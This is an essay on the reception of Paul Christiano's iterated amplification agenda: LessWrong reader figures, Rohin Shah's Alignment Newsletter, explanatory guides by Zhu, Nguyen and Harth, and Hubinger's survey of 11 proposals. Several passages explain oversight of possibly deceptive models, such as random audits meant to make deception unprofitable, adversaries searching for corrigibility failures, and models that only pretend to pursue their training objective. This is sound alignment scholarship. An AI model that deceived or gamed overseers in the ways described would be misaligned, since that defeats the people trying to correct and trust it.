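Outside accounts of Christiano's ideas scored higher on LessWrong than his own posts. *Corrigibility* scored highest among the 18 entries in the index, with 57 points, while Zhu's FAQ had 128 and Yudkowsky's critique 124. Both are older than the sequence, so growth in LessWrong's readership cannot explain the difference. However, voters may have been less excited by reprints, and an FAQ on a whole agenda will interest more people than one post about part of it. The index also omits *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which might have scored higher.

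Interest seems to have fallen as the sequence went on. On LessWrong, the posts in part two averaged 38 points, those in part three 34, the three indexed posts from part four 33, and those in part five 24. Some readers may have given up, and others may have followed Christiano's advice to skip what did not interest them. The later posts are also more technical. Readers who reached the end still commented a lot, and *Thoughts on reward engineering* drew 30 comments, the most of any of the 18 indexed posts.

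The last two posts, *Security amplification* and *Meta-execution*, could have lost some readers because of a fault on the site. Someone noticed that they were missing from the sequence's overview, although notes at the foot of earlier posts announced them. Both were back by October 2025. The omission had little visible effect on their votes. They had 21 and 20 points, only slightly fewer than the 24 for *Reliability amplification*, which came just before them.

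### A reader still confused after finishing it

One comment under *The Steering Problem* shows the effect of ordering better than any of these figures. The commenter had read the whole sequence, and much of it twice, but was still "pretty confused" by the structure of the first part. *The Steering Problem* is about how to make good use of a system that already has human-level abilities, whereas iterated amplification trains a system from the ground up. The commenter could not see how the opening post connected with the rest, and suspected that they had misunderstood something.

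*The Steering Problem*, one of the four posts from Christiano's early blog, predates the scheme it introduces in the sequence. Christiano moved it to the front, but this did not adapt it to the posts that followed. Someone writing a new guide would probably have changed its starting assumption or explained how it differed from that of the later posts. Readers may still have understood it.

Another reader defended the post, saying that Christiano's other posts had made particular details very clear but not why they mattered. *The Steering Problem* gave the reason, which was that people would soon be able to build AI for well-defined tasks, but being useful is not a well-defined task. The reader also said that many people had long been confused about the motivation for Christiano's research, and that far more now understood it at a basic level than three years earlier. They credited the sequence,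 Zhu's FAQ, Evan Hubinger's posts, a later essay by Christiano and other people's writing on LessWrong. This is direct testimony that the sequence helped, but it doesn't show how much the sequence contributed compared with the other sources.

The confused commenter had also found the scheme's motivation obvious, because most training procedures plainly fail at outer alignment, which means they reward something other than what people want. The defender pointed out that "outer alignment" had no name when the sequence came out. Later readers could draw on ideas that the first readers did not have, so some of the explanations may have looked unnecessary to them.

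### On the starter list after Christiano had moved on

The sequence stayed the same while Christiano's research changed. In 2021, the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* recommended four introductory sequences to people new to the field: the three from the launch and Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*. One newcomer who followed the recommendation enjoyed the first few of Christiano's posts, then noticed that many dated from 2018 and asked whether anyone was still pursuing the approach. Christiano replied that he still found the approach plausible.

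The FAQ strongly influenced at least one other beginner, who found it in late 2021 and took it "quite seriously/literally". This reader started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list, found it a confusing introduction, and did not immediately realize there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences. They called their experience just one data point and suggested linking to a course. A later commenter said the list had become even more outdated, with nothing on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and that Christiano's work "now extends far beyond IDA". Someone who worked on the forum agreed and offered to use a replacement paragraph if anybody sent one.

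In September 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still recommended the same four sequences. LessWrong's copy of *Iterated amplification* still introduced the scheme as "one current approach to alignment", a description from 2018. Another starter guide, the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course syllabus, includes only one post from that sequence, *Prosaic AI alignment*, as optional reading for the first week.

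Christiano made some corrections, but readers have to open the individual posts to find them. When he first wrote about meta-execution, he called it his leading contender for amplifying both security and capability. He later added a note to *Security amplification* saying it was now clear that meta-execution could not work on its own, yet meta-execution remains the last item on the reading list. In September 2026, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* still contained the phrase he regretted, and his retraction was still in the comments.

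## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

Christiano's reading sequence kept his ideas in the order he had chosen in 2018, while Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter covered them as they came out, along with much of the other work being published on AI alignment. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. His comment on *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* had started much of the discussion under that post.

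The newsletter began at a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that the researchers take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already collected and summarised papers for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone. After testing the newsletter on colleagues for just under two months, he sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. By the second issue it had 141 subscribers.

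### A spreadsheet with a weekly email

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah asked readers to think of him as the maintainer of a giant spreadsheet who also sent out a list of changes every week. Each row covered one paper or post, with columns including category, authors, summary and "My opinion". A script turned the new rows into an email. Readers who came across a title could search for it in the spreadsheet and read the summary before deciding whether to read the whole text. Shah suggested trying this with Christiano's post "Prosaic AI alignment".

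In 2021 Shah said that the summary column contained things the original authors would agree with, and the opinion column contained what he believed. He often showed authors both before publication, and they were usually happy apart from a few specific points. But he tended to leave claims he thought were wrong out of the summary, unless they were central. His judgement therefore affected the summaries as well as the opinions, and readers had no way to notice the omissions.

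The script produced two versions of each issue, one public and one for CHAI, and Shah put his strong critiques only in the CHAI version. He did this because he worried about the newsletter's influence on the field, did not want to alienate people, and expected with about 90% probability to think better of a piece of research he disliked after talking to its authors. He admitted that holding back made him more likely to give readers a wrong impression. A mild opinion of one of Christiano's posts in the public version is therefore weak evidence that Shah had no serious objection to it, although he did express stronger disagreements elsewhere, including on the Alignment Forum.

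The summaries were at first meant to help researchers decide what to read. By April 2019 Shah wanted the longer ones to be enough for anyone who did not need a deep understanding of the results. For papers, he often aimed to write something more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion. Two years later he called the two kinds of summary "advertisements" and "explanations". Advertisements state the problem and the results, while explanations also give the key insights, explain the jargon and may include examples, so that readers can learn from a text without opening it. By then he had moved towards explanations, and sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic.

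*Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), an index on LessWrong of all the issues, lists universality as the headline topic of issue 81, as a possible solution to conceptual difficulties in intent alignment. Christiano had planned a post on universality for his sequence but left it out. The newsletter had no fixed reading list, so it could fill such gaps.

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue and 700 to 800 hours in the first year. He thought he would not otherwise have spent 300 to 400 of those hours on reading and summarising. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks began contributing summaries in the autumn of 2018. By September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over publishing, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

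### More readers, but no more clicks

Shah published subscriber numbers, open rates and click rates for the email edition in April 2019 and April 2021. Multiplying each rate by the number of subscribers gives roughly how many people opened a typical issue and how many clicked on a link in it.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | Just over 50% | 39% |
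| Opens per issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | 4% |
| Clicks per issue | 89–133 | About 98 |
| Clicks per 100 opens | 20–30 | About 10 |

The number of opens doubled, but clicks stayed within their earlier range or fell. In 2019, between a fifth and a third of the people who opened an issue clicked on something. In 2021, only about a tenth did.

Shah was not too worried. He expected some subscribers to lose interest and stop opening the emails without unsubscribing. He had also done nothing to publicise the newsletter, so it probably had fewer new subscribers, who he guessed were more likely to open it. He attributed the fall in clicks to each issue now summarising fewer items, which gave it fewer chances to interest a reader, and to his more explanatory summaries, which left readers with less need for the originals.

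A reader survey that year somewhat supports the last explanation. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the regular summaries 4.27 on average, but rated the newsletter only 3.91 as a source of interesting things to read. However, the long single-topic summaries, which explained the most, got the lowest rating, 3.88. The survey had only 66 responses, and people working in the field seemed much more likely to respond than typical readers.

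The figures cannot show whether the summaries took readers away from Christiano's posts. They combine clicks on every link in an issue, and a researcher who had already read a post on the Alignment Forum had no reason to click on it. They also exclude people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, used the spreadsheet, or listened to Robert Miles's podcast version. People who opened the email may not have read it. Early in the pandemic the open rate alternated between less than 20% and more than 40%, and Shah did not know why.

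It was also unclear who the subscribers were. In 2019 Shah thought only 100 to 200 of the 889 could be researchers in AI safety, strategy or policy, even if most people in those fields had subscribed. He looked up 25 subscribers at random. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject, and he could not easily find five others. The rest were students, people at AI start-ups, and people interested in both AI and existential risk.

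One reader suggested that many subscribers were considering a career in the field. The reader estimated that there were about 10,000 effective altruists, of whom 16% considered AI risk a top priority, and guessed that half of those were thinking of working on it, which makes 800 people, close to the number of subscribers. Shah found this roughly plausible, but from his own experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field.

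Shah was surprised that outsiders found the newsletter useful, since he wrote for technical researchers and left much of the jargon unexplained. He suggested that the summaries might give people an illusion of understanding, but thought it more plausible that he had overestimated how hard the newsletter was to follow. A second-year college student told him that they looked up whatever they did not understand and had started to build a useful knowledge base this way. Another reader said they did not know how they would find all the new research without the newsletter. Both comments show that people used it, but neither mentions Christiano's work.

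### How the newsletter covered Christiano's sequence

When the forum's sequences resumed in January 2019, Shah told subscribers to treat the new posts as though he had highlighted them. The newsletter gave Christiano's posts their own heading, "Iterated amplification sequence", next to one for Shah's sequence on value learning. Subscribers could therefore follow Christiano's sequence in order without opening the forum.

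One entry under the heading was OpenAI's 2018 paper on iterated amplification, which Shah had already covered in no. 30. He reprinted that summary and his opinion, calling the paper his new favourite explanation of how the scheme works but warning that it left much of Christiano's thinking unexplained because it covered only one training method. Readers would not have found this outside reaction on the forum's page for the sequence.

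A few weeks later, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* (Shah, 2019), another issue of the newsletter, covered two posts from part four of the sequence. One was *Capability amplification*, in which Christiano explains amplification with the question about salt and sugar. Shah left out that example and defined capability amplification as taking an existing policy, or way of behaving, and producing a better one, perhaps with much more time and computing power. His definition is more general, but it gives a newcomer little idea of what the person in the scheme does.

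Much of Shah's summary covers how far amplification can go. Policy C is reachable from policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C in which amplifying each policy produces one at least as good as the next. An obstruction divides all policies into two sets, L and H, such that amplifying a policy in L never produces one as good as any policy in H. Shah also left out Christiano's test case for this, the textbook on general relativity.

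He also explained that capability amplification corresponds to the amplification step of the wider scheme, and that reward engineering, the subject of the other post, corresponds to distillation. This was useful to anyone reading the posts one at a time, because the sequence had put them in a separate part from the descriptions of the scheme.

In his comments on the post, Shah considered whether it could help locate the hard part of AI safety. Starting from a weak policy does not by itself make the problem easier, because people with an efficient way to improve any weak policy could apply it repeatedly to a neural network with random weights until they had solved the whole problem. It helps more to start with a stronger policy that is already aligned, such as a person working briefly on short inputs. But Shah was more interested in the assumption that plenty of time and computing power would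 be available. He was fairly optimistic that a person who thought for long enough could reach what now counts as superhuman performance. The open question was whether people could get the same result in the structured way that the scheme requires.

The other post, "The reward engineering problem", is about how to reward an agent, A, so that people will be happy with its behaviour if it learns to get a high reward. An overseer, H, provides the reward, and the post assumes that H is smarter than A. This may seem odd, since people usually worry about AI that is smarter than they are. Shah explains in an aside that H can be a person with AI tools, and together they may be smarter than the system they are training. Cotra had left out the need for such a capable overseer.

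Even a smarter overseer can be fooled, because by default only A has access to the process that produced its action. If A has to draw an original picture but instead makes small changes to an existing one, H may not realise this without seeing how A made the picture.

The summary compares three methods. In direct supervision, H rewards each action. In imitation learning, A copies H. In inverse reinforcement learning, the developers infer a reward function from H's behaviour and use it to train A. Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning may produce strange behaviour if A cannot do what H does. Direct supervision avoids this problem but takes a lot of H's time.

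Shah ranked these methods in his opinion but not in his summary. He thought direct supervision was the most promising, combined with robustness and semi-supervised techniques that might reduce the time it takes. He considered A's hidden information the strongest argument that any solution to alignment will need transparency into how AI systems work. He also questioned how much depended on solving the problem. Iterated amplification with current systems needs a solution because distillation trains the model on a reward, but another approach to alignment might not. His opinion could show a newcomer which part of the post mattered most to another researcher.

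### Christiano's work in the 2018-19 Review

In January 2020 Shah brought two years of research together in one post, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. He wrote a short version of about 1,600 words and a long one of about 8,300 that included his own opinions in italics.

Shah left out the names of authors and organisations and suggested that readers judge the arguments without relying on trust in whoever made them. Readers could therefore learn about iterated amplification without learning that it was Christiano's idea. Someone who took it up this way might never mention him, so counting references to Christiano would underestimate how far his ideas had spread.

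The review divides Christiano's agenda between two main headings. It puts intent alignment and corrigibility under "Robustness". Shah explains that an AI system can't be expected to avoid every mistake, since people make mistakes too, and that intent alignment is a more realistic goal. Corrigibility is one way to achieve it, but an AI could be aligned without being corrigible if it correctly inferred people's values and took control in order to act on them.

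Ordinary training gives good behaviour on average, which is not enough if a single failure could be catastrophic. One proposal is to train an adversary to search for situations in which the system stops being corrigible, and then train the system not to fail in them. The adversary should be more capable than the system so that it can find all of these situations. Under the next heading, "Scaling to superhuman abilities", Shah introduces iterated amplification and debate as ways to get such an adversary.

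Christiano's sequence presents iterated amplification first and treats robustness as one of the gaps that researchers still have to fill. Shah's review reverses the order, starting with robustness and presenting iterated amplification as a way to help achieve it. Shah said he had ordered topics by how they were connected, not by importance, but the new order also made it easier to accept part of the agenda without the rest. He thought that reliably finding failures of corrigibility would achieve much of the value of the whole agenda, even without iterated amplification. The full scheme would add an adversary that was smarter than the system and, if all went well, already aligned.

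In the review, Shah also clarifies what counts as iterated amplification, which Leike had found unclear in 2018. He describes it as a broad class of algorithms that alternate between amplification, which loses some efficiency, and distillation, which loses some capability. This class includes recursive reward modeling but excludes debate, which Leike had understood to be part of amplification, because debate doesn't alternate between the two steps. Shah still thought that iterated amplification and debate would probably succeed or fail together, since both try to reach the answer that an enormous tree of people would give.

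According to the review, the main objection to factored cognition is that some problems need a large context or a flash of insight. Shah replies that people in the tree may use a method just because it works, even if they cannot explain it. He also notes that the model trained under the tree's supervision may not be aligned even if the tree is. The key claim in favour of the scheme is universality, which here means that the tree "knows" any facts that a sufficiently smaller computation knows.

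Shah used quantilization, an older method, to show how small risks can grow when a process is repeated, as Christiano had feared for his own scheme. Quantilization picks at random from the best fraction of the actions a base policy might take. If it picks from the top fifth, the risk of failure may grow up to fivefold each round. A worst-case risk of 1% becomes 5% after one round and 25% after two. After three, the formula gives 125%, which is no longer a useful limit.

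Other research received much less space. Shah gave a list of links for decision theory and said he did not follow the subject closely enough to summarise it. He barely touched on interpretability for the same reason. Readers who relied on the review for an overview of the field would have learned far more about Christiano's agenda than about these areas, partly because Shah knew that agenda better.

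### Information cascades

In 2019 Shah considered whether the newsletter could do harm by creating information cascades. He believed nearly everyone in the field read it. If he stated a belief in the newsletter, many researchers might adopt it, and each might then become more confident because the others seemed to agree, even though they had all got the belief from him.

He was not too worried. The newsletter contained so much that some readers would always forget any given idea, so he doubted it could spread a single idea widely. The possible exceptions were big ideas that he repeated often. His main example was his general opposition to the way Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought about AI safety, but their view still seemed common among researchers. He also would have been surprised if researchers accepted a big idea solely because others did, though he thought they might give other people's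 beliefs too much weight.

A reader agreed that the risk was very low, because the newsletter clearly separated Shah's views from the authors' and people in the field were unusually alert to information cascades. The reader added that it would be a bad sign if nothing in the newsletter ever won wide agreement, because either the field was settling no questions or Shah was leaving out the ideas that settled them. As a precaution, two contributors could write different opinions on the same paper.

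Shah replied that the danger was in the cases where he was wrong. Journalists are also clearly separate from the people they write about, yet readers often uncritically accept what they write. He worried mainly about researchers reading outside their own areas. He agreed that the risk was not major, but he was not confident that the safeguards were enough.

Some of these safeguards weakened over the next two years. By 2021 Shah was summarising fewer articles at greater length, so each idea had less competition for readers' attention. He had taken on six more people after a call for contributors in August 2019, but more than half of the team no longer wrote summaries, and he was again writing most of the content. A smaller share of readers who opened the emails clicked through to the originals. These changes somewhat weakened Shah's 2019 reasons for thinking a cascade unlikely, but they don't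 prove that one took place.

He also wrote in 2021 that he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. His views had settled soon after the first retrospective, and he thought other researchers would probably choose quite different articles. He warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, and said it was no longer as good an overview of the field.

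This probably favoured Christiano. Shah already preferred what he took to be Christiano's way of dividing the problem, and he summarised two new posts by Christiano in the issue that explained his editorial policy. In 2019 he said he often failed to cover good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. He did cover some of it, including a full issue in 2020 on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of separating an agent from its environment. But Christiano's posts were more likely than this work to reach readers with an explanation by someone who understood and broadly liked them.

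The newsletter's effect on readers' beliefs is hard to judge. In its first year, Shah received a comment on its content only about once every three or four weeks, not counting one colleague's comments. Of the first 52 issues, 34 have no comments on LessWrong. Shah considered that readers might be silent because they already believed what he was telling them. He thought it more likely that the material was new to them and they agreed with it once they had read it.

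### How the newsletter ended

By May 2022 the newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, but Shah, who had by then moved to DeepMind, had not sent an issue for months. The podcast edition of the next issue, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), came out on 5 July with the title "Sorry for the long hiatus!" Shah explained that he had been very busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to start again but could not promise weekly issues. Most of no. 172 was a list of jobs and other announcements.

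Shah produced only one more issue. No. 173, on DeepMind's recent language models, is the last in his index on LessWrong and the latest episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, where it appeared on 21 July 2022. In 2019 he had planned to continue for three months after any decision to stop, so that the newsletter would not end abruptly. The reasons he gave for the hiatus probably also explain why the newsletter ended. Lack of reader interest seems a less likely cause, since the issue apologising for his absence has 54 points on LessWrong, more than all but three of the other issues.

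## Long guides to the agenda and Christiano's corrections to them

Shah's newsletter mostly explained Christiano's posts one or two at a time. Between 2018 and 2020, Alex Zhu, Chi Nguyen and Rafael Harth each wrote a long guide to how the ideas fit together. Christiano checked all of Zhu's guide and part of Nguyen's. Nguyen's guide still includes his comments, so readers can see what a careful outsider got wrong.

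### Alex Zhu's FAQ

Zhu, who worked independently, had been very confused about the agenda. He compared notes with other confused people and went back to Christiano many times before publishing *Paul's research agenda FAQ* in July 2018. He recommended Cotra's summary as an introduction and used the FAQ to answer objections people raised after reading that kind of summary.

Zhu describes one misconception that could easily have come from Cotra's comparison with AlphaGo Zero. People thought the whole scheme was to run an aligned assistant for longer, train a new assistant to imitate the result, and repeat. Zhu says this captures how ability grows but omits what is supposed to keep the system aligned. He says imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the assurance of alignment comes from rewarding the model for actions its overseer approves of and making it explain why it took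 them.

Zhu compares these checks to tax audits. Examining every action thoroughly would cost too much, so the overseer examines a few at random and punishes subversion very harshly. He gives no formula, but suppose the overseer audits a fraction q of actions, a successful deception is worth G to the model, and the penalty for getting caught is P. Deception doesn't pay if

qP > (1 − q)G

If the overseer audits 1% of actions, the penalty for deception has to be more than 99 times the gain from it. This assumes that an audit always detects deception, which requires the overseer to understand the model's reasoning. Zhu calls that a major open problem and says Christiano was working on it more than on any other part of the agenda.

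The FAQ also distinguishes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, people can only pass questions down the tree and receive answers. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and use a shared memory, so the tree can build up knowledge that no one person has. Most people used "HCH" to mean the weak version, but by then Christiano meant the strong one. Critics who pointed out the limits of the weak version might have been attacking something he no longer proposed. Zhu admits he was still confused about how HCH related to the trained system's reasoning.

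Zhu's defence of universality is less convincing. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion. This follows from his assumptions, but he gives no evidence that a less able person is only slower, which a sceptic would dispute.

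After publication, Zhu added a note saying Christiano had no major disagreements with the FAQ and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views. Yudkowsky, whose critique also served as a summary of the scheme for many readers, had said he didn't want to spend a lot of effort arguing with the FAQ until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it. The endorsement gave critics a fixed text to answer. But readers could no longer see the serious errors Christiano had found in the drafts, which other people were probably making too.

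### Chi's guide, with the errors left in

Chi Nguyen had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. She wrote her guide in about four weeks in 2019, during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. She planned to restructure and correct it, but published it in August 2020 without doing so. Christiano had by then reviewed the first third to half, and she pasted his comments into the text word for word.

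Chi thought no existing resource was both easy to understand and complete. Christiano's sequence could be quite difficult, while Cotra's post and Miles's video were easy but left out many details. Zhu's FAQ clarified important points without showing where they fit in the whole agenda. Chi also listed a long interview with Christiano on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which explained some of the intuitions but was not comprehensive.

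She wrote her guide to fill this gap. She chose to be "wrong rather than vague" so that readers could identify her mistakes, and Christiano found quite a few.

| Subject | What Chi wrote | Christiano's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | The scheme is a safe version of self-play | It has no particular tie to self-play, and he wants to compete with deep learning in general |
| Mistakes | The design should prevent catastrophic mistakes | It is only meant to prevent intentional catastrophic actions |
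| Corrigibility | A corrigible AI is also intent-aligned | He doesn't really think so, though he may have said it |
| Duration | Iteration could take anything from seconds to millennia | It takes exactly as long as ordinary training |
| Contribution | The agenda argues that the loop can be very powerful | He didn't add much, because others had covered this |
| End result | The strongest AI possible | The best AI that available data, computing power and current kinds of method can produce |
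| Definition | Any process that raises ability and then learns from the result | He didn't mean to define anything that applies outside machine learning |

Five of these change what Christiano was claiming, but the last two are harmless simplifications. Christiano offered a "small tweak" to the end result, and Chi's broad definition mainly let her use everyday examples, such as learning karate by imitating a master.

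In self-play, a system learns by playing against itself. Chi probably associated it with the scheme because the standard example, AlphaGo Zero, learns that way. Christiano replied that AlphaGo Zero and the early work on expert iteration just happened to use board games, and that DeepMind's later MuZero used the same loop on single-player games. Readers who accepted Chi's version might conclude that the scheme couldn't help a system that learns by imitating people, although Christiano thought AI might well develop in that direction.

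The error about catastrophic mistakes is more serious, because it overstates what Christiano promised the scheme would do. Chi understood that an intent-aligned AI could still fail at its task, for example by painting a user's wall the wrong colour. But she wrote that the scheme would have to produce an AI competent enough to avoid catastrophic mistakes. Christiano commented that people could make a well-meaning AI more competent, or avoid using it where its failures would be catastrophic, as they would with a human assistant. A critic who relied on Chi's wording could count any disastrous accident as a failure of iterated amplification.

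Chi imagined one AI system that keeps amplifying and distilling itself until it can improve no further, which is why she thought the process might last for millennia. Christiano was describing a way to train models, in which the rounds happen during training. He hoped developers would use the method every time they trained a system with deep learning. He expected them to produce many separate systems with narrower abilities, which would look basically the same as the unaligned systems they would otherwise have built.

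Chi seems to have accurately reported Christiano's view of corrigibility from an April 2018 source, but his view had since changed. He now thought it didn't matter much whether corrigibility implied intent alignment. The important points for him were that an intent-aligned AI would try to be corrigible if its user wanted that, that it would probably succeed if corrigibility was easy, and that corrigibility seemed sufficient for a good outcome.

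One reader then asked for an example of a corrigible AI that was not intent-aligned. Someone suggested the case of a user who wants an AI to act on its own best guesses, and who may even prefer that nobody can correct it, so that its behaviour is predictable to others. An AI that knew this and still let the user correct it would be corrigible but not intent-aligned.

Christiano's remark about his contribution fits what he told Leike in 2018, that others had reached the loop without him. He also wanted Chi to discuss safety before asking how powerful the scheme could get, because the limits she had in mind apply only to the safe version. He wrote that expert iteration aimed at a fixed reward lacks those limits "but it will be safe", though his argument seems to need "unsafe". Chi kept the apparent slip because her policy was to copy his words exactly.

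### The part Christiano did not review

Christiano's comments stop before Chi reaches HCH, the methods for keeping each round safe, and the ways the scheme could fail. These parts include some of her best explanations, but Christiano didn't check them.

Chi explains reliability amplification with the example of Kim, who is very unlikely to steal just for fun but has a small chance of starting to do so each year. She gives no figures, but suppose the chance is 0.1% a year. If Kim lived for 10,000 years, she would almost certainly steal at some point. Now suppose three copies of Kim steal only if at least two of them agree. If their lapses are independent, the risk falls to about 0.0003% a year, or about 3% over the whole period, but using three copies takes three times as much work.

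This protection fails if Kim always steals when a crush says to, because all three copies would then agree. Security amplification is meant for such cases.

Chi also gives more space than Cotra or Zhu to ways the scheme might fail. She includes Wei Dai's worry that some kinds of task may be easier to split up than others. If designing more destructive weapons is easier to split up than finding ways for people to cooperate, the scheme could make the world more dangerous even if every system it produces is intent-aligned.

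Readers found problems in this half too. Cotra had people directing amplification, but Chi says in a footnote that AI systems will probably have to run both steps themselves eventually, or lose out to competitors. One reader couldn't see how this fitted with Chi's statement that "we" could still correct the AI while it was running. Another suggested that people might still be able to stop the process and change it. A third questioned her description of distillation as the step that saves computation, because amplification is also supposed to make training more efficient than imitating people.

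Chi reminded readers in the comments that Christiano had not seen the second half of the guide. But when someone asked for his current views on corrigibility, she suggested they might assume that he endorsed whatever he had not commented on in the part he reviewed. In her introduction, though, she says that his review doesn't imply that he endorses any part of the guide.

Shah enjoyed the guide and called it significantly more comprehensive than earlier descriptions. He thought that seeing Chi's first understanding beside Christiano's correction was more useful than reading a corrected version would have been, because it showed a misunderstanding that was probably common.

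A LessWrong moderator agreed and later promoted the guide to the site's curated selection. Seeing both interpretations had helped the moderator find the right one better than either would have alone. The promotion came late because the guide was so long and several other alignment posts were waiting. The guide got 120 points on LessWrong but 38 on the EA Forum, where Chi had also posted it.

### Rafael Harth's guide

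Three months later, Harth (2020) wrote *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* for people who had found the existing explanations confusing or intimidating. He had already written an explanation of inner alignment "like I'm 12". He listed Chi's guide, Zhu's FAQ and Christiano's sequence as alternatives, and asked only that readers know what outer alignment is.

This gave him a quicker way to motivate the scheme than earlier explainers had. Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't reward it for being useful, and a system trained to give answers people like isn't rewarded for whether they are true. Harth argues that people have struggled to find any training method for very capable systems that doesn't clearly reward the wrong thing. Iterated amplification and debate were exciting because they might be exceptions.

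Harth explains the scheme through Hannah, who has the same role as H in Cotra's summary. He calls the version in which she works with the latest model "stock IDA", because amplification could in principle work in other ways. The name covers both the imitation and reward versions, which one of Cotra's readers had wanted to tell apart, because Harth leaves the method of distillation open.

Harth mainly adds a comparison with debate, Geoffrey Irving's proposal, and describes it using the same tree of questions. In stock IDA, Hannah has to find the sub-questions herself, and each training example covers one question and the layer just below it. A debate follows one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. One copy of an AI attacks a single step of another copy's argument, then a single part of that step, until the dispute is simple enough for Hannah to judge.

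The path stays short even when the tree is huge. If every question splits into three and the tree has ten layers below the first question, it contains 88,573 questions, but a debate passes through only 11 of them. Hannah can trust the result only if the debaters are good enough to find the weakest step. If the critic misses that step, she may check a sound part of a bad argument and accept the whole argument.

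Harth explains all this without discussing corrigibility, which Chi put at the centre of the agenda. His condition for distillation is that an honest Hannah should produce an honest model. He prefers systems that act only when someone asks them a question, and he warns that this might not represent the original agenda. Readers of the two guides would get different ideas of what each round has to preserve.

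Harth's guide got about 75 points and a dozen comments. One commenter wasn't sure the world needed another explanation of these proposals but thought this was a good one to point people to.

### Did the guides bring anyone to the work?

Chris Olah and Shan Carter had made a general case for such writing in their essay "Research Debt" (2017). When researchers explain ideas badly, everyone who comes later has to repeat the effort of understanding them. Olah and Carter wanted people who explain ideas well to be recognized as contributing to research. In a 2022 LessWrong post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called for more people to explain alignment ideas in this way.

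The organisation that runs LessWrong also counts clearer explanations as intellectual progress. In its 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it estimates that learning the field from public writing took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. By this estimate, the later material saved each newcomer at least 170 hours, about as long as Chi spent on her guide if she worked full-time. But the estimate covers the whole field, and the organisation made it while asking for about $3 million.

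The best evidence that a guide recruited someone is Evan Hubinger's account of Zhu's FAQ. Hubinger already knew "bits and pieces" of the agenda, but he wrote that the FAQ was the first thing that made him feel he understood all of it, and that it was "a major contributing factor" in his coming to work on the agenda. He later led a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, according to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a funding page. Eli Tyre also praised the FAQ as one of the big public steps in clarifying Christiano's ideas, although he had given Zhu feedback on it.

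No one who commented on Chi's guide on LessWrong said that it had led them to work on the agenda. But Harth wrote his guide partly as background for his own research, a mostly original series on factored cognition.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) is an explainer that was openly meant to recruit researchers. It combines a technical description of the scheme with three projects that others could take up. Stuhlmüller worked at Ought.

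The first project was to train a model to solve high-school mathematics problems by splitting them up. One problem in the suggested dataset gives e(c) = −2c³ + c and u(n) = −n³ − n², defines f(j) as −118e(j) + 54u(j), and asks for the derivative of f. A model could make a separate call for each term, getting 236j³ − 118j and −54j³ − 54j². Another call would add them to get 182j³ − 54j² − 118j, and a last one would find the derivative, 546j² − 108j − 118.

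The second project applied the scheme to models that learn the internal steps of a computer program as well as its output. The third, on adaptive computation, studied when a system should rely on its fast distilled model and when it should use more computation for amplification.

*Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019), an overview for the forum, said its authors were not working on the projects but were interested in collaborating. Two readers wanted a follow-up on what the authors had heard from people who took up the projects or decided not to. At least one person planning an experiment considered the list, thought adaptive computation looked the most interesting, and meant to ask Evans which project was least crowded.

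Richard Möhn's *Farlamp documentation* describes an independent project that adapted the system from OpenAI's 2018 paper to reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released the original code with a warning not to expect it to run. Möhn thanks Saunders for providing his own version of the code, and Christiano for advice and funding. Reading about the scheme may have interested Möhn in it, but he also needed money, advice and code from people who already worked on it.

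## Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals

Evan Hubinger compared Christiano's agenda with all its main alternatives, whereas Zhu and Chi explained it on its own and Harth compared it only with debate. Zhu's FAQ had helped bring Hubinger to the agenda. He was a research fellow at MIRI when he posted his survey on the Alignment Forum in May 2020, and a paper version followed in December.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger says that earlier work rarely compared approaches directly and concentrated on outer alignment, which concerns what the training objective rewards. It paid less attention to inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained model actually pursues that objective. A model might do well in training for some other reason, for example because it is pretending to pursue the objective. Each of the 11 proposals therefore includes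 a way to address both problems, and Hubinger evaluates them all on the same four criteria.

Christiano and Shah gave feedback on the survey and on a talk that preceded it. But Hubinger warned readers to treat every description as his own version of an approach, which its proposers might not endorse.

### The four tests

The first two tests are outer and inner alignment. For outer alignment, Hubinger imagines a model that does as well as possible on its training objective and asks whether people would like the result. For inner alignment, he asks what would make training produce a model that is trying to meet that objective.

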